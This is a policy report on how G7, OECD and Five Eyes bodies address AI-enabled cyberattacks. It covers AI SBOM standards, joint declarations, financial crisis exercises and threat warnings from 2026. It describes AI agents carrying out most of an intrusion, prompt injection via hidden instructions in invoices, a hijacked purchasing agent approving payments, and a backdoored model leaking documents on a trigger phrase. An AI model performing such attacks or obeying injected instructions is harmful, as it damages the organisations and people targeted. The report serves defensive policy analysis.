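# AI-enabled cyberattacks at the G7 and the OECD: which forums have taken up the issue and what they could add

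## What AI-enabled cyberattacks are and how the G7 and the OECD work

An AI-enabled cyberattack is an intrusion, theft or disruption in which the attacker uses an artificial intelligence (AI) system to do part or most of the work. In the autumn of 2026, several governments warned that such attacks were increasing. The attacks cross borders easily. The attacker, the rented servers, the company that built the AI model and the victim may be in four different countries, and each party sees only part of what happened.

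The Group of Seven (G7) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) have both taken up AI-enabled cyberattacks. Their members are mostly wealthy democracies, which use the two bodies to coordinate their policies. The G7 is an informal group of seven governments and the European Union. The OECD is a treaty organisation with about forty member countries and a permanent staff in Paris. Neither investigates cyberattacks, so what they can add depends on what their members contribute at meetings and do afterwards.

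### The basic terms

In October 2026, an AI-enabled cyberattack compromised the European Commission. The attackers reportedly used a tool called ARTEX (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). ARTEX is software for penetration testing, in which a security team tries to break into a system with the owner's permission to find the holes before criminals do. Attackers can use the same software to break in without permission. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes attackers using ARTEX and similar tools from the first survey of a target through to copying out its data.

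The words "part or most" make the definition broad. It covers a fraudster who uses a chatbot to correct the grammar of a phishing email. It also covers the GTG-1002 campaign, which the AI developer Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and in which Anthropic's own model did most of the intrusion work. Agencies that set different thresholds for AI involvement will report different numbers of attacks for the same month.

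An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Suppose someone gives an agent a company's web address and tells it to break in. The agent lists the company's internet-facing systems, sends a request to one of them and, if refused, changes the request and tries again. If it finds a password in a forgotten file, it uses it to log in and continues the attack. The FBI lists similar behavior as signs of an agent at work: fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests and the use of newly found credentials.

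Capability theft means acquiring an AI model's capabilities without its developer's consent. The simplest case is an intruder who copies the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, from the developer's servers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, and the developer cannot see or restrict that use. A rival can also acquire capabilities without a break-in, by training its own model on another model's answers (distillation) or by hiring away someone who knows the developer's trade secrets. Capability theft overlaps with AI-enabled cyberattacks only when an attacker uses an AI agent to steal a model.

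### Three matters under one heading

Official texts often treat attacks made with AI, attacks on AI systems and the use of AI in defence as a single topic. For example, ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, lists "the cybersecurity challenges associated with artificial intelligence" among the G7 group's subjects in *The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group*. That phrase could refer to any of the three.

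Some attacks target AI systems. The FBI's announcement is mainly about attackers who use AI, but it also warns of instructions hidden in emails, invoices or customer tickets. A company's AI tool can read an invoice, mistake the hidden text for a command and make a payment. The attacker may not have used AI at all. As a remedy specific to this kind of attack, the FBI wants a human to approve payments and changes to records whenever the tool reads material from outside.

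Defenders use AI largely to find and repair software flaws before anyone exploits them. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November that AI was speeding up both steps. As an example, he said the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Horne's colleague David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defensive systems are not yet mature enough to rely on.

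The separation matters for information sharing because different parties hold the relevant information in each case. After an attack made with AI, the victim has the network records, and the model's developer may have a log of what the attacker typed. If the attacker ran an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, no developer has a log. Evidence of an attack on an AI system lies mostly with the company operating it. In defence, the sensitive information is the list of unfixed flaws, which software makers have good reason to keep to themselves for a while.

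### The threat in late 2026

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI. Its blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), covers what the agency calls agentic offensive frameworks, which are software that uses an AI agent to attack a target. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. The NCSC named six frameworks and described ARTEX as the most prominent. Attackers' costs had fallen, largely because they could combine freely available frameworks with cheap open models or with model access bought from illegal resellers.

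The rest of the assessment is less alarming. According to Martin, none of the weaknesses that the attackers exploited was new. The agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run, but they were noisy and therefore easy to detect. The NCSC judged that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. This finding matters to any forum deciding where to put its effort, but it covers only the attacks that the agency learned of, and it is less likely to learn of quiet ones. The NCSC expects that later frameworks may put stealth first.

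British assessments also changed quickly. In early November, officials pointed to a surge in newly discovered software flaws, but experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation. By December, the NCSC had published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), whose title is much more urgent than the language used in November.

Japan has the most detailed figures. Companies there must report leaks of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission, which published monthly totals for the first time in *Recent Trends in Leaks of Personal Data through Unauthorised Access* (2026). It received 166 reports of leaks through unauthorised access in April, 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October, a daily rate about five times September's. The 2,094 reports received since April already exceeded the 1,256 received in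 the whole previous fiscal year.

Several things make the October jump hard to interpret. The figures are provisional and may count one incident more than once, since a company and the contractor holding its data may both report it, and a single break-in at a cloud provider can produce reports from many customers. The table omits reports from finance and telecommunications, which go to other ministries, and has no column for AI. The link to AI comes from commentary such as Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), which describes many of the breaches as "thought to be" the work of attackers with AI tools. According to *Government Cautions Businesses after Series of Data Leaks* (Umebayashi, 2026), Japan's National Cybersecurity Office also noted attackers' use of AI when it cautioned businesses in November but, consistent with the British view, traced several of the leaks to missing basic measures.

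The FBI followed on 5 December with a warning that since at least October attackers had run AI-enabled campaigns worldwide against several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. (The announcement uses "super intelligence" instead of "AI" because of a presidential order, as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.) The FBI did not identify the victims or the attackers. In the same week the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

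The British and American warnings use words like "marked" and "numerous" rather than figures, and the Japanese series has figures but does not separate out AI. All three countries indicate a rise, but the public figures do not yet show how much of it is due to AI. Agencies could probably narrow the range by pooling their case files.

### How the G7 works

The G7 countries are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part. *What Does the G7 Do?*, a guide by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calls the EU a "nonenumerated" member, represented at summits by the presidents of the European Council and the European Commission. The group first met in 1975, after the oil crisis, and remains informal, with "no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members", according to the French Ministry for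 Europe and Foreign Affairs' *France's action in the G7* (2025).

One country holds the G7 presidency each calendar year. It sets the agenda, hosts the summit, organises the other meetings and supplies the staff and money. Italy held the presidency in 2024 and Canada in 2025; France holds it in 2026 and the United States will in 2027. The incoming government does not have to keep the previous presidency's subjects on the agenda, but it can choose to continue a working group.

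Most of the G7's work takes place below the level of presidents and prime ministers, in tracks that are each led by one kind of minister. France organised seven for 2026: foreign affairs, development, trade, finance, digital, environment and home affairs. Almost 60 working groups sit under these tracks, and the leaders' personal advisers, known as sherpas, prepare the summit. According to the French Treasury's *France's G7 Presidency in 2026*, central bank governors join the ministers in the finance track, and their deputies hold technical meetings in between. A single cyberattack can concern several tracks. If a foreign state's hackers use an AI agent to rob a bank, the case concerns finance ministers because of the bank, digital ministers because of the AI model and foreign ministers because of the state behind it.

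G7 decisions are not legally binding, and each member has to carry them out through its own laws, budgets and agencies. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *The Group of Seven* points out that they still carry political weight because other countries and international organisations look to them. The group has also occasionally set up lasting bodies. The French foreign ministry counts among the G7's achievements the Financial Action Task Force, which writes the international standards against money laundering and has its own secretariat at the OECD.

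The weight of a G7 text depends partly on its form. All the members negotiate a joint declaration, or communiqué, and agree to it by consensus. A chair's statement is the presidency's own text. The University of Toronto, which keeps an archive of G7 documents, notes that a chair's summary may contain views that not every participant has accepted. Both forms appeared in autumn 2026. The foreign ministers' text of 10 November, *Joint declaration following the G7 Foreign Ministers Meeting in Paris* (German Federal Foreign Office, 2026), opens with "We, the G7 Foreign Ministers". Three weeks earlier, the digital ministers met online to discuss AI security, and their meeting ended in a chair's statement, according to *G7 Digital Ministers Issue Chair's Statement on Frontier AI Safety* (Akinai, 2026). A presidency may choose this form because a government objects to something or because time is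 short. Outsiders usually cannot tell which reason applied, or which members support a given sentence.

The G7 leaders have also found it harder to agree. They issued no overall communiqué in 2025 or 2026 and instead released joint statements on single subjects. The aim in 2026 was to avoid exposing disagreements between the United States and the European members, according to Jiji Press' *G7 Seen Skipping Joint Communique at June Summit*.

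### How the OECD works

Unlike the G7, the OECD has a budget, a permanent secretariat of economists, lawyers and statisticians, and a founding treaty that has been in force since 1961. Its members include all the G7 countries and others such as South Korea, Australia and Mexico, but not China or Russia. The European Commission takes part in its work.

National officials meet in committees, each responsible for a field of policy, and in working parties, which handle narrower subjects and report to a committee. Typically the secretariat drafts a paper, the delegates debate and amend it over several meetings, and the committee sends the result to the Council, where every member has a seat. The Council decides by consensus, so one government can block a text, though it may also abstain and let the others go ahead.

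The Council can adopt decisions, which are legally binding on the members that do not abstain, but in digital policy it normally adopts recommendations, which are not legally binding. Members that adhere to a recommendation accept a political expectation to do their best to follow it, and the responsible committee usually reports back some years later on how far they have done so.

Much of the OECD's influence comes from comparison. Members supply data under common definitions, so each government can see how it compares with others. In a peer review, officials from some member countries examine the policy of another. Under the OECD's anti-bribery convention, examiners from two countries question the government under review, and the findings become public. The only penalty in a peer review is embarrassment, and the reviewers need something they can check.

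Some material on OECD websites has not gone through this process. The organisation's AI incident monitor collects news reports and sorts them with the help of AI. One entry, *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks*, summarises findings by Google's threat researchers on the use of AI agents in theft and extortion. It carries a notice that the monitor's contents do not represent the official views of the OECD or its members. Such entries record what the press has published and contain no evidence from victims.

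The G7 can draw political attention to an issue but has no staff, so it often hands tasks to the OECD. It did this with the questionnaire in which AI developers voluntarily report how they follow the G7's 2023 code of conduct.

### Four questions for any forum

Whether a forum helps against AI-enabled attacks depends on who takes part, what they are allowed to tell each other, what they produce, and whether anyone acts differently as a result.

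What a meeting can discuss depends on who attends. Foreign ministers can accuse a state of an attack, but they cannot compare traces of the intrusion as cybersecurity agencies can. If no AI developer attends, there may be no one present who knows what the attacker asked the model to do.

Participants in a forum's meetings may still be unable to speak freely. The FBI published internet addresses and file-name patterns from its cases but withheld the victims' names. Even within Japan's government, breach reports are divided between ministries. If members exchange only what they have already made public, the forum does little more than reduce the amount they have to read.

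Forums may produce a paragraph in a declaration, technical guidance, a crisis exercise or shared incident data. Observers are tempted to judge a forum by its texts because these are the easiest to find and count.

Changed behaviour is the hardest to establish, because a government or company that acts after a meeting might have done so anyway. The best evidence is a specific, dated change that someone can trace to the forum's work, such as a new reporting rule, a sanction or a repaired system. The change can be modest. If the NCSC is right about the attacks it saw, a forum would have prevented most of them, without sharing any secrets, by getting more organisations to fix old, well-known vulnerabilities.

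## The cybersecurity agencies: the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group and the Five Eyes

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group brings together the national agencies that help organisations prevent cyberattacks and recover from them, such as Britain's NCSC and France's ANSSI. Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States also belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance whose other members are Australia and New Zealand. Both groups issued texts on AI and cybersecurity in May and June 2026.

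### The Italian and Canadian presidencies

Italy proposed the working group early in its 2024 presidency. Bruno Frattasi, the director general of Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN), wanted a "permanent structured group" of the G7 countries' agencies, and Decode39 (2024), an Italian news site, reported that other agency heads had responded well. The group first met in Rome on 16 May 2024. The European Commission, the EU's cybersecurity agency (ENISA), and deputy national security advisers from the United States and Japan also attended.

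Attackers' use of AI was on the agenda from the beginning. According to Decode39's *First G7 cyber group agrees on info-sharing to defend democracies*, Frattasi said the agencies had a responsibility to monitor AI systems that "may be used for malicious purposes", including large language models. The participants also promised to share more information about incidents, countermeasures and major threats to critical infrastructure. They stressed the importance of not paying ransoms to hackers, according to Free Malaysia Today's *G7 nations seek better protection against cyberattacks* (2024). Press accounts of the meeting give no details of how the agencies would share information.

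The group began with two lines of work, one on critical infrastructure and one on AI. It later split the AI work into securing the AI supply chain and protecting against malicious generative AI, as Decode39 reported in *Italy’s G7 drive for unified cyber resilience*. The supply-chain work has since produced two papers on a software bill of materials (SBOM) for AI. The work on malicious generative AI, which is closer to AI-enabled attacks, does not appear to have produced a paper of its own.

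The agencies may have found the supply chain easier to write about. They already had years of experience with SBOMs for ordinary software, and they could agree on a list of components without revealing anything about a victim. A useful paper on malicious AI would probably need evidence from real cases. Italy also used bilateral agreements for that kind of exchange. In 2024 the ACN signed memoranda with its counterparts in Australia, Japan and Canada on sharing threat intelligence and coordinating incident response.

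Canada took over as chair in 2025. In a chairs' statement for the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2025), co-chairs Sami Khoury and Colin MacSween recommended security by design, which means building protection into a product from the start. They also planned a second meeting for the autumn. Under Canada, the group published its first SBOM paper and practical advice on post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers.

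### The SBOM for AI

An SBOM is a list of the components in a piece of software. Software makers build their products largely from parts that other people wrote, and a customer who does not know which parts a product contains cannot tell whether a newly discovered flaw affects it. AI systems pose the same problem and contain additional components, chiefly models and their training data.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set out the concept in June 2025 and roughly outlined what such a list of an AI system's components should contain. G7 experts worked out the details between August 2025 and February 2026. Italy's ACN and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) led the negotiations, and the experts decided by consensus. On 12 May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published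 the resulting "minimum elements", which all seven countries' agencies issued jointly in collaboration with the European Commission.

The minimum elements consist of 50 fields in seven groups, which the agencies call clusters.

| Cluster | Number of fields | What the fields record |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who compiled the list, when and with what tool, plus a digital signature |
| System level properties | 9 | The system's components and producer, its intended use, and how data moves through it |
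| Models | 13 | Each model's name, version, producer, known weaknesses, training method and licence |
| Datasets | 10 | Where the data came from, what it contains and how sensitive it is |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware needed to run the system |
| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certifications, the producer's security policy and known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Results of security tests, and operating figures such as uptime |

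The list is voluntary. The agencies wrote that it creates no requirements, standards or legislation, though some members' laws may already cover parts of it. They set no target for how many developers should adopt it.

Specialists mostly welcomed the list. In CyberScoop's *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI 'ingredients list'*, Dmitry Raidman of the software security company Cybeats estimated that it covered 80 to 90% of what was needed. Daniel Bardenstein of Manifest Cyber also praised it but questioned how easily organisations could put it into practice. Both men have built tools that generate such lists, so they have an interest in seeing them adopted. Allan Friedman, who worked on SBOMs for the US government, objected to the title. Since nothing in the list is mandatory, he said, "These aren't the minimum elements." As a result, two suppliers can both follow the guidance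 and leave out different fields.

### How a defender would use it

Suppose researchers discover that someone has tampered with an open-weight model so that a certain phrase makes it leak the documents it is reading. A hospital runs forty AI systems from a dozen suppliers and does not know which contain the model. If it has a software bill of materials (SBOM) for each system, its security team can search these for the model's name, version and identifier. The team can then compare hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. Any change to the file changes its hash, so a match confirms that the hospital has the same file the researchers examined.

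Hashes cannot identify modified copies. If a supplier trained the model further on medical texts, the weights changed and so did the hash. The team then has to rely on the model description, where the supplier should have recorded which earlier model it started from. Next, the team can use the data flow field to see which databases and outside services each affected system connects to, and disconnect the most exposed systems first. The security fields link to a register of known vulnerabilities and to the supplier's security contact, who can tell the hospital whether a fix is ready.

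With the lists, the hospital could search in minutes, if the entries are accurate, instead of writing to every supplier and waiting for replies. The agencies allow compilers to enter "unknown" for a model's hash if they have no access to the file. Several other fields may contain only a link to documentation, which someone then has to read. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group acknowledged that an SBOM alone does not provide enough security and recommended connecting it to tools that scan for vulnerabilities.

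The benefit is smaller against the attacks that the NCSC and the FBI described in late 2026. If an AI agent exploits a flaw in a listed component, a good SBOM helps the defender find and repair other systems with the same flaw, which matters more as attackers get faster. But an agent that logs in with a password from a forgotten file doesn't need a flawed component, and an SBOM cannot show that an intrusion is under way. Raidman mainly criticized the G7 guidance for dealing poorly with runtime, meaning what an AI system does while it is operating. An attacker who runs ARTEX also has no reason to give anyone a list of its components.

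Even for defenders' own AI agents, the list does not include how much a system may decide without a human, information that would help a security team estimate the damage if someone took the system over. The experts considered adding a field for this and recognised its relevance, but left it out, noting that different jurisdictions might deal with autonomy in other ways, for example through safety requirements. A hospital's SBOM could therefore be complete without showing whether its AI system only drafts letters or also sends them.

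### The declaration of 27 May 2026

Two weeks after publishing the SBOM, the group met in Paris and adopted a joint declaration, whereas the Canadian meeting a year earlier had ended in a chairs' statement. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) set four priorities for the French presidency: post-quantum cryptography, AI, telecommunications and the security of small and medium-sized companies. The paragraph on AI is the longest of the four.

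The declaration covers attackers' use of AI only in a general sentence saying that hostile actors are turning language models into weapons and a later reference to "increased automation". The agencies did not mention AI agents, although Anthropic had disclosed the GTG-1002 campaign six months earlier. They also gave no example of an AI-enabled attack or estimate of how common such attacks were. They recommended responding to automation by applying "fundamental cybersecurity principles" and modernising systems. This advice is consistent with the NCSC's later findings, but the declaration does not set out which of the basics an organisation that has neglected them should tackle first.

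The passage on attacks against AI systems is somewhat more concrete. It covers model poisoning (tampering with a model or its training data), compromised software suppliers and the theft of sensitive data, but not the theft of the models themselves. The agencies pointed to two remedies, the SBOM for AI and "regulation, policies or guidance", as appropriate. The second leaves each government free to choose between binding rules and advice.

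As AI speeds up the discovery of flaws, a security team may receive more fixes than it can install at once. In the declaration, the agencies therefore favoured "smart, efficient patching" that deals with the most critical vulnerabilities first. They did not define "critical" or suggest how many days an organisation should take to install a fix. They also wrote that countries "could look to" existing AI security standards or those in preparation, but did not name any.

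Much of the AI paragraph lists things that can or could help. The group uses firmer language on post-quantum cryptography, writing that organisations "can no longer afford to delay" the change. In September it followed up with a separate call to action, which ANSSI's *Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition* (2026) describes as an urgent appeal to decision-makers in companies and governments. The group does not seem to have issued anything similar on AI.

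None of the agencies promised to do anything specific about AI by a particular date. The declaration lists better information sharing among the group's aims, as Frattasi had two years earlier, but it does not set up a channel for threat data, which would need rules on who sends what, in which format, how quickly and who may see it. The agencies may have such arrangements in private. If so, they have not told the companies that would have to supply much of the data, and no AI developer is a member of the group.

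The European Commission welcomed the declaration and listed what the EU was doing on each of its four subjects (European Commission, 2026). The concrete measures it listed are the EU's own: a 2025 roadmap with deadlines for post-quantum cryptography, a law requiring manufacturers to keep digital products secure throughout their life, and an action plan on AI and cybersecurity that officials were still preparing. The roadmap and the law predate the declaration, so they are not effects of it. The action plan might count as an effect if the Commission adopts measures that it can trace to discussions with the other G7 agencies.

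### The autumn meeting and the American presidency

The group planned a second meeting for autumn 2026 to review progress and complete its work before the United States took over the chair for 2027. As of early December, there appears to be no public report of that meeting or its decisions. It may have taken place in private, or the agencies may still be preparing its results. The September appeal on post-quantum cryptography seems to be the group's latest publication.

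The warnings grew sharper over the same months. The agencies met in May, before the surge that the NCSC dates to September. An autumn meeting would have been their first chance as a group to compare cases from the surge. Even a short joint assessment could have shown whether Japan's jump in reported data leaks had the same causes as the British and American incidents.

No handover plan seems to be public either. The declaration states only that the chair will pass to the United States. Canada's chairs had announced the transfer to France in nearly the same words, and the SBOM experts then continued their work under the same Italian and German leadership. This arrangement could also help in 2027, since a project led by two members does not depend entirely on the country in the chair. However, the AI project has now delivered its main product, and the group has not announced a successor.

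### The Five Eyes texts

On 22 June 2026, less than four weeks after the Paris declaration, six cyber security agency heads from the Five Eyes countries issued a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), a three-page paper for company boards and executives. They expected frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, to surpass what the industry anticipated and transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months".

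The agencies did not say exactly what would happen within those months. CyberScoop took them to mean that the hacking abilities of models such as Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Daybreak would become broadly available within the year, but the agencies named no model or company. The later rise in attacks, which the NCSC reported in November, fits the part of the warning that predicted AI would make attacks easier for more people. But the attackers were still relying on known weaknesses, so the evidence at that point did not show that AI had transformed what they could do.

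The Five Eyes agencies recommended five measures: connect fewer systems to the internet, install security updates faster, replace or isolate software that its maker no longer supports, control who can log in to important systems, and rehearse the response to a break-in. They acknowledged that none of this was new. The advice is easier to follow than the Paris declaration's "modernisation across the board" because a company's directors can check progress, for example by asking the security chief how many unsupported systems the company still runs. But the agencies also set no deadlines for companies and made no commitments of their own.

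The same six agencies had already published a much more detailed text on 1 May, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre [ASD's ACSC], 2026). It covers how organisations can safely use their own AI agents, and it discusses attackers mainly as people who might trick or hijack those agents.

The guidance covers five kinds of risk. An agent may have more access than it needs, its designers may have set it up badly, or it may behave in ways nobody intended. Errors can spread from one agent to others connected to it, and it may be hard to establish afterwards which agent or person caused the damage.

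In one of the agencies' hypothetical examples, a company lets an agent approve purchases and gives it broad access to email, contracts and the finance system. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses and can then change contracts and approve payments through the agent. Because the agent has permission to do these things, the logs look normal and no alarm goes off. To prevent this, the agencies recommended giving each agent its own identity and only the access its task requires. They also recommended that credentials expire when the task is finished and that a person approve any action where a mistake could do serious harm. They advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that do not involve sensitive information.

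This advice addresses autonomy, which the G7 experts had left out of the SBOM. The two groups' work is otherwise compatible, and the Five Eyes agencies' reading list includes the 2025 G7 paper. It also includes a European standard on baseline security for AI models, a kind of reference the Paris declaration lacks.

The guidance includes a short section on threat intelligence, meaning information about attackers and their methods. The agencies wrote that knowledge of threats specific to AI agents was still developing and that industry reports concentrated on the misuse of AI platforms. They urged security practitioners and researchers to work with major AI developers and governments to compile this information. Like the G7 texts, the guidance creates no new channel for this, but the agencies referred readers to an existing American guide to collaboration on AI security.

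### Whether shared intelligence makes the difference

The Five Eyes members have exchanged secret intelligence for decades, but rules on classified material restrict what they can pass to the rest of the G7. Little in their two texts required secret sources, although both are more useful to a company than the Paris declaration. The guidance on agents draws on public frameworks and made-up scenarios, and CyberScoop noted that the June statement did not specifically cite classified sources or methods for its timeline. Neither text describes a particular attack or lists technical traces that a defender could search for.

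The kind of document explains much of the difference. A declaration covering four subjects in about two pages will always be vaguer than a technical manual. A large group can evidently be precise when the subject is not secret. When the G7 agencies wrote a technical document themselves, they defined 50 fields, down to which types of identifier a model should carry. In 2026 a still larger group agreed on general rules for SBOMs. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (NCSC-NZ, 2026) lists the agencies of India, South Korea and Czechia among its co-authors. Those rules also apply to AI software, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026).

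The forecast of "months" is harder to explain this way. The British, Canadian and American agencies took part in both groups, and within four weeks they endorsed a G7 text with no timetable and a Five Eyes text with a very short one. Shared intelligence may have made the five countries more confident. Five governments may also have found it easier to agree on a blunt sentence than seven governments and the EU, or the June statement may have been blunter in order to get executives' attention. Outsiders cannot tell from the published texts which explanation is right.

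The FBI alone has published more that defenders can use than the Five Eyes have, though the Five Eyes members may share more in private. A security team can search its own records for the traces listed in the FBI's December announcement on the day it reads them. Either the G7 working group or the Five Eyes could issue similar material jointly, and an alert that combined traces from several countries would probably help catch more attackers than one based on American cases alone.

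## The financial authorities: the G7 Cyber Expert Group

The G7 finance ministers and central bank governors set up the G7 Cyber Expert Group in 2015 to advise them on cyberattacks. This was nine years before the national cybersecurity agencies first met as a G7 group. The Cyber Expert Group deals only with the financial sector. Besides issuing texts, it rehearsed a cyberattack on all seven countries at once in 2024 and 2026.

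### Members and powers

The group consists of officials from finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and securities regulators. Neither banks nor AI developers are members, though private firms have joined at least one of its exercises.

The group has no power over banks, but many of its members do in their own countries. A supervisor can inspect a bank, demand to see its recovery plans and order it to fix any gaps.

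Governments also have a practical reason to cooperate here, because payments and securities trades cross borders. If attackers disable a clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers, banks in several countries may not know by the end of the day who owes them money.

### The statement of September 2025

The group's main text on AI is a five-page statement, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (G7 Cyber Expert Group, 2025). It deals separately with attacks made with AI, attacks on AI systems and the use of AI in defence.

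The group expected AI to give attackers more precision, speed and scale. A criminal can use it to write phishing messages tailored to each recipient, or to imitate a colleague's voice or face. Machine learning can speed up the search for weaknesses in a network or a software library. The group also thought AI might produce malware that changes in real time to avoid detection, which would let less skilled criminals attempt more sophisticated attacks.

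Its list of defensive uses is longer. A bank can use AI to notice unusual traffic in its network, catch new patterns of payment fraud and spot the deepfakes that some applicants use to get past identity checks. AI can also find flaws in the bank's software, help decide which to patch first, summarise incidents for security staff and monitor suppliers.

AI systems have weaknesses of their own, such as manipulated training data, leaks through public AI tools and hidden instructions. The group also worried that, because the industry buys from the same few suppliers, a cyber incident at one AI provider could hit all the banks that depend on it. The damage would depend partly on whether those banks could switch to another provider.

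The statement then lists seven questions that financial institutions may want to consider. They include whether a bank has updated its incident response plans for AI-enhanced attacks, whether its systems can resist impersonation and whether anyone reviews anomalies in the logs. The group suggested that authorities build up their own expertise, encourage good governance, keep in touch with technology firms and academics, and add AI to existing risk management.

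The group's statement is not binding and "does not set guidance or regulatory expectations", a limit that the regulatory news service MLex also stressed in *G7 warns finance ministers, central banks of AI cyber risks, opportunities* (2025). A regulatory expectation is something a supervisor tells banks it will look for, such as a yearly test of their backups, and a bank that ignores it can expect trouble at the next inspection. A bank that answers "no" to all seven of the group's questions faces no consequence unless its own supervisor asks them too.

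The group did mention AI agents, which the cybersecurity agencies left out of their Paris declaration eight months later. But it described them mainly as writers of phishing messages and as systems whose complexity and autonomy bring new cybersecurity risks. It did not describe an agent that carries out most of an intrusion, as in the GTG-1002 campaign. By September 2026, *When machines attack* (2026), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute in Basel, treated this as an existing capability, stating that frontier models can find critical vulnerabilities, write working exploits and carry out complex, multi-step operations. The Cyber Expert Group does not appear to have revised its statement since.

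### The exercises of 2024 and 2026

On 17 April 2024 the group simulated a large-scale cyberattack on financial market infrastructure and firms in every G7 country. According to the Banque de France, 23 financial authorities took part, along with private companies. The aim was to improve how the authorities communicate and coordinate their responses in a cross-border crisis.

An invented case shows why that needs practice. Suppose attackers corrupt the records of a clearing house in Paris. The French authorities want to keep quiet until they know what happened. Banks in London and New York notice missing payments and call their own supervisors, who have heard nothing. One central bank announces that the problem is under control, while another offers emergency loans. Customers see the contradictory messages and start withdrawing money. To prevent this, officials need to know whom to call,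 what they may tell each other and who speaks first, but they don't need to understand the malware.

The next exercise ended on 18 May 2026. The G7 Cyber Expert Group's notice, *G7 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026), describes another simulated large-scale attack across all G7 countries, intended to test improvements that earlier simulations and workshops had pointed to. Finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities took part in the exercise, which covered incident response, recovery and crisis communication. The notice does not give the number of participants and, unlike the French account of 2024, does not mention private firms. It also does not indicate whether the simulated attackers used AI.

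The group also announced a long-term exercise strategy to make the simulations more frequent and consistent. It has not published a timetable, but the gap between exercises will presumably be shorter than the two years between these two. Francis Brooke of the US Treasury said in the same notice that the department wanted to deepen practical cooperation through the group during the American presidency in 2027. The cybersecurity agencies have made no comparable public announcement about their own work under that presidency.

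The group has not published the results of either exercise. It wrote that it had "successfully concluded" the 2026 exercise, but did not disclose which improvements it tested, whether they worked, or how long the authorities took to reach each other. Some secrecy makes sense, since a list of failures would help a real attacker, but a few overall figures would reveal much less. For instance, the group could publish the time between the first report in one country and the first joint call, and compare it with the 2024 figure.

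In 2025 the group published related best practice on reconnection, the stage after an attack when other institutions decide whether a bank they cut off is safe to link up with again. A technical annex followed in August 2026, which the Bank of Japan announced in *G7サイバー・エキスパート・グループによる再接続枠組みのベストプラクティスに関する技術的付属文書の公表*. Reconnection matters whether or not the attacker used AI, and an agreed procedure could save days of argument.

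### New models and the meeting in Paris

The 2026 exercise ended on the day the finance ministers and central bank governors opened a two-day meeting in Paris. The heads of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank, the OECD and the Financial Stability Board joined them (G7, 2026). Much of the concern about AI centred on Mythos, an Anthropic model that is strong at finding software vulnerabilities.

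Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, called for prompt patching on the first day, according to Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026), a transcript from Japan's financial regulator. Jiji Press' *G7 Expresses Concern over Rising Interest Rates* (2026) reported that the G7 had agreed to share information and "draw up concrete measures" against AI cyberattacks. Katayama's account the next day, in Financial Services Agency's *Summary of the Joint Press Conference by Minister Katayama* (2026), was slightly more modest. She said the ministers would strengthen information exchange among G7 experts and work on identifying best practices.

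By July, Katayama had turned to the more specific question of which flaws a bank should repair first when an AI model finds too many to fix at once. She said the G7 would discuss criteria for that choice, according to Adnkronos' *Japan’s Katayama Says G7 to Discuss AI Defense Standards* (2026). She wanted banks to identify critical areas beforehand, including protection against deposit outflows. Such criteria would fill a gap in the cybersecurity agencies' declaration, which did not define "critical" flaws. The G7 does not seem to have published any criteria yet. The G7 leaders also made a request to the Cyber Expert Group at their Evian summit in June.

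### The Financial Stability Board's letter

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. It is part of the G20 system, which includes China and Russia, and not the G7. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, is also governor of the Bank of England. According to A&O Shearman's *FSB letter to G20 finance ministers on financial stability risks* (2026), Bailey's letter to the ministers is dated 28 August and was published three days later, the day a G20 meeting began in Asheville, North Carolina.

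Bailey, who chairs the FSB, raised AI-enabled attacks with the G20's finance ministers, describing the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk as the "most immediate concern". Several news reports took this to mean the most immediate concern for the whole financial system, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system*, placed it above every other threat to stability. The press release from the FSB (2026) can also be read more narrowly. The phrase appears in a paragraph about frontier AI, after one about strained bond markets, private credit and high share prices, so it may mean only the most immediate of the concerns that frontier AI raises.

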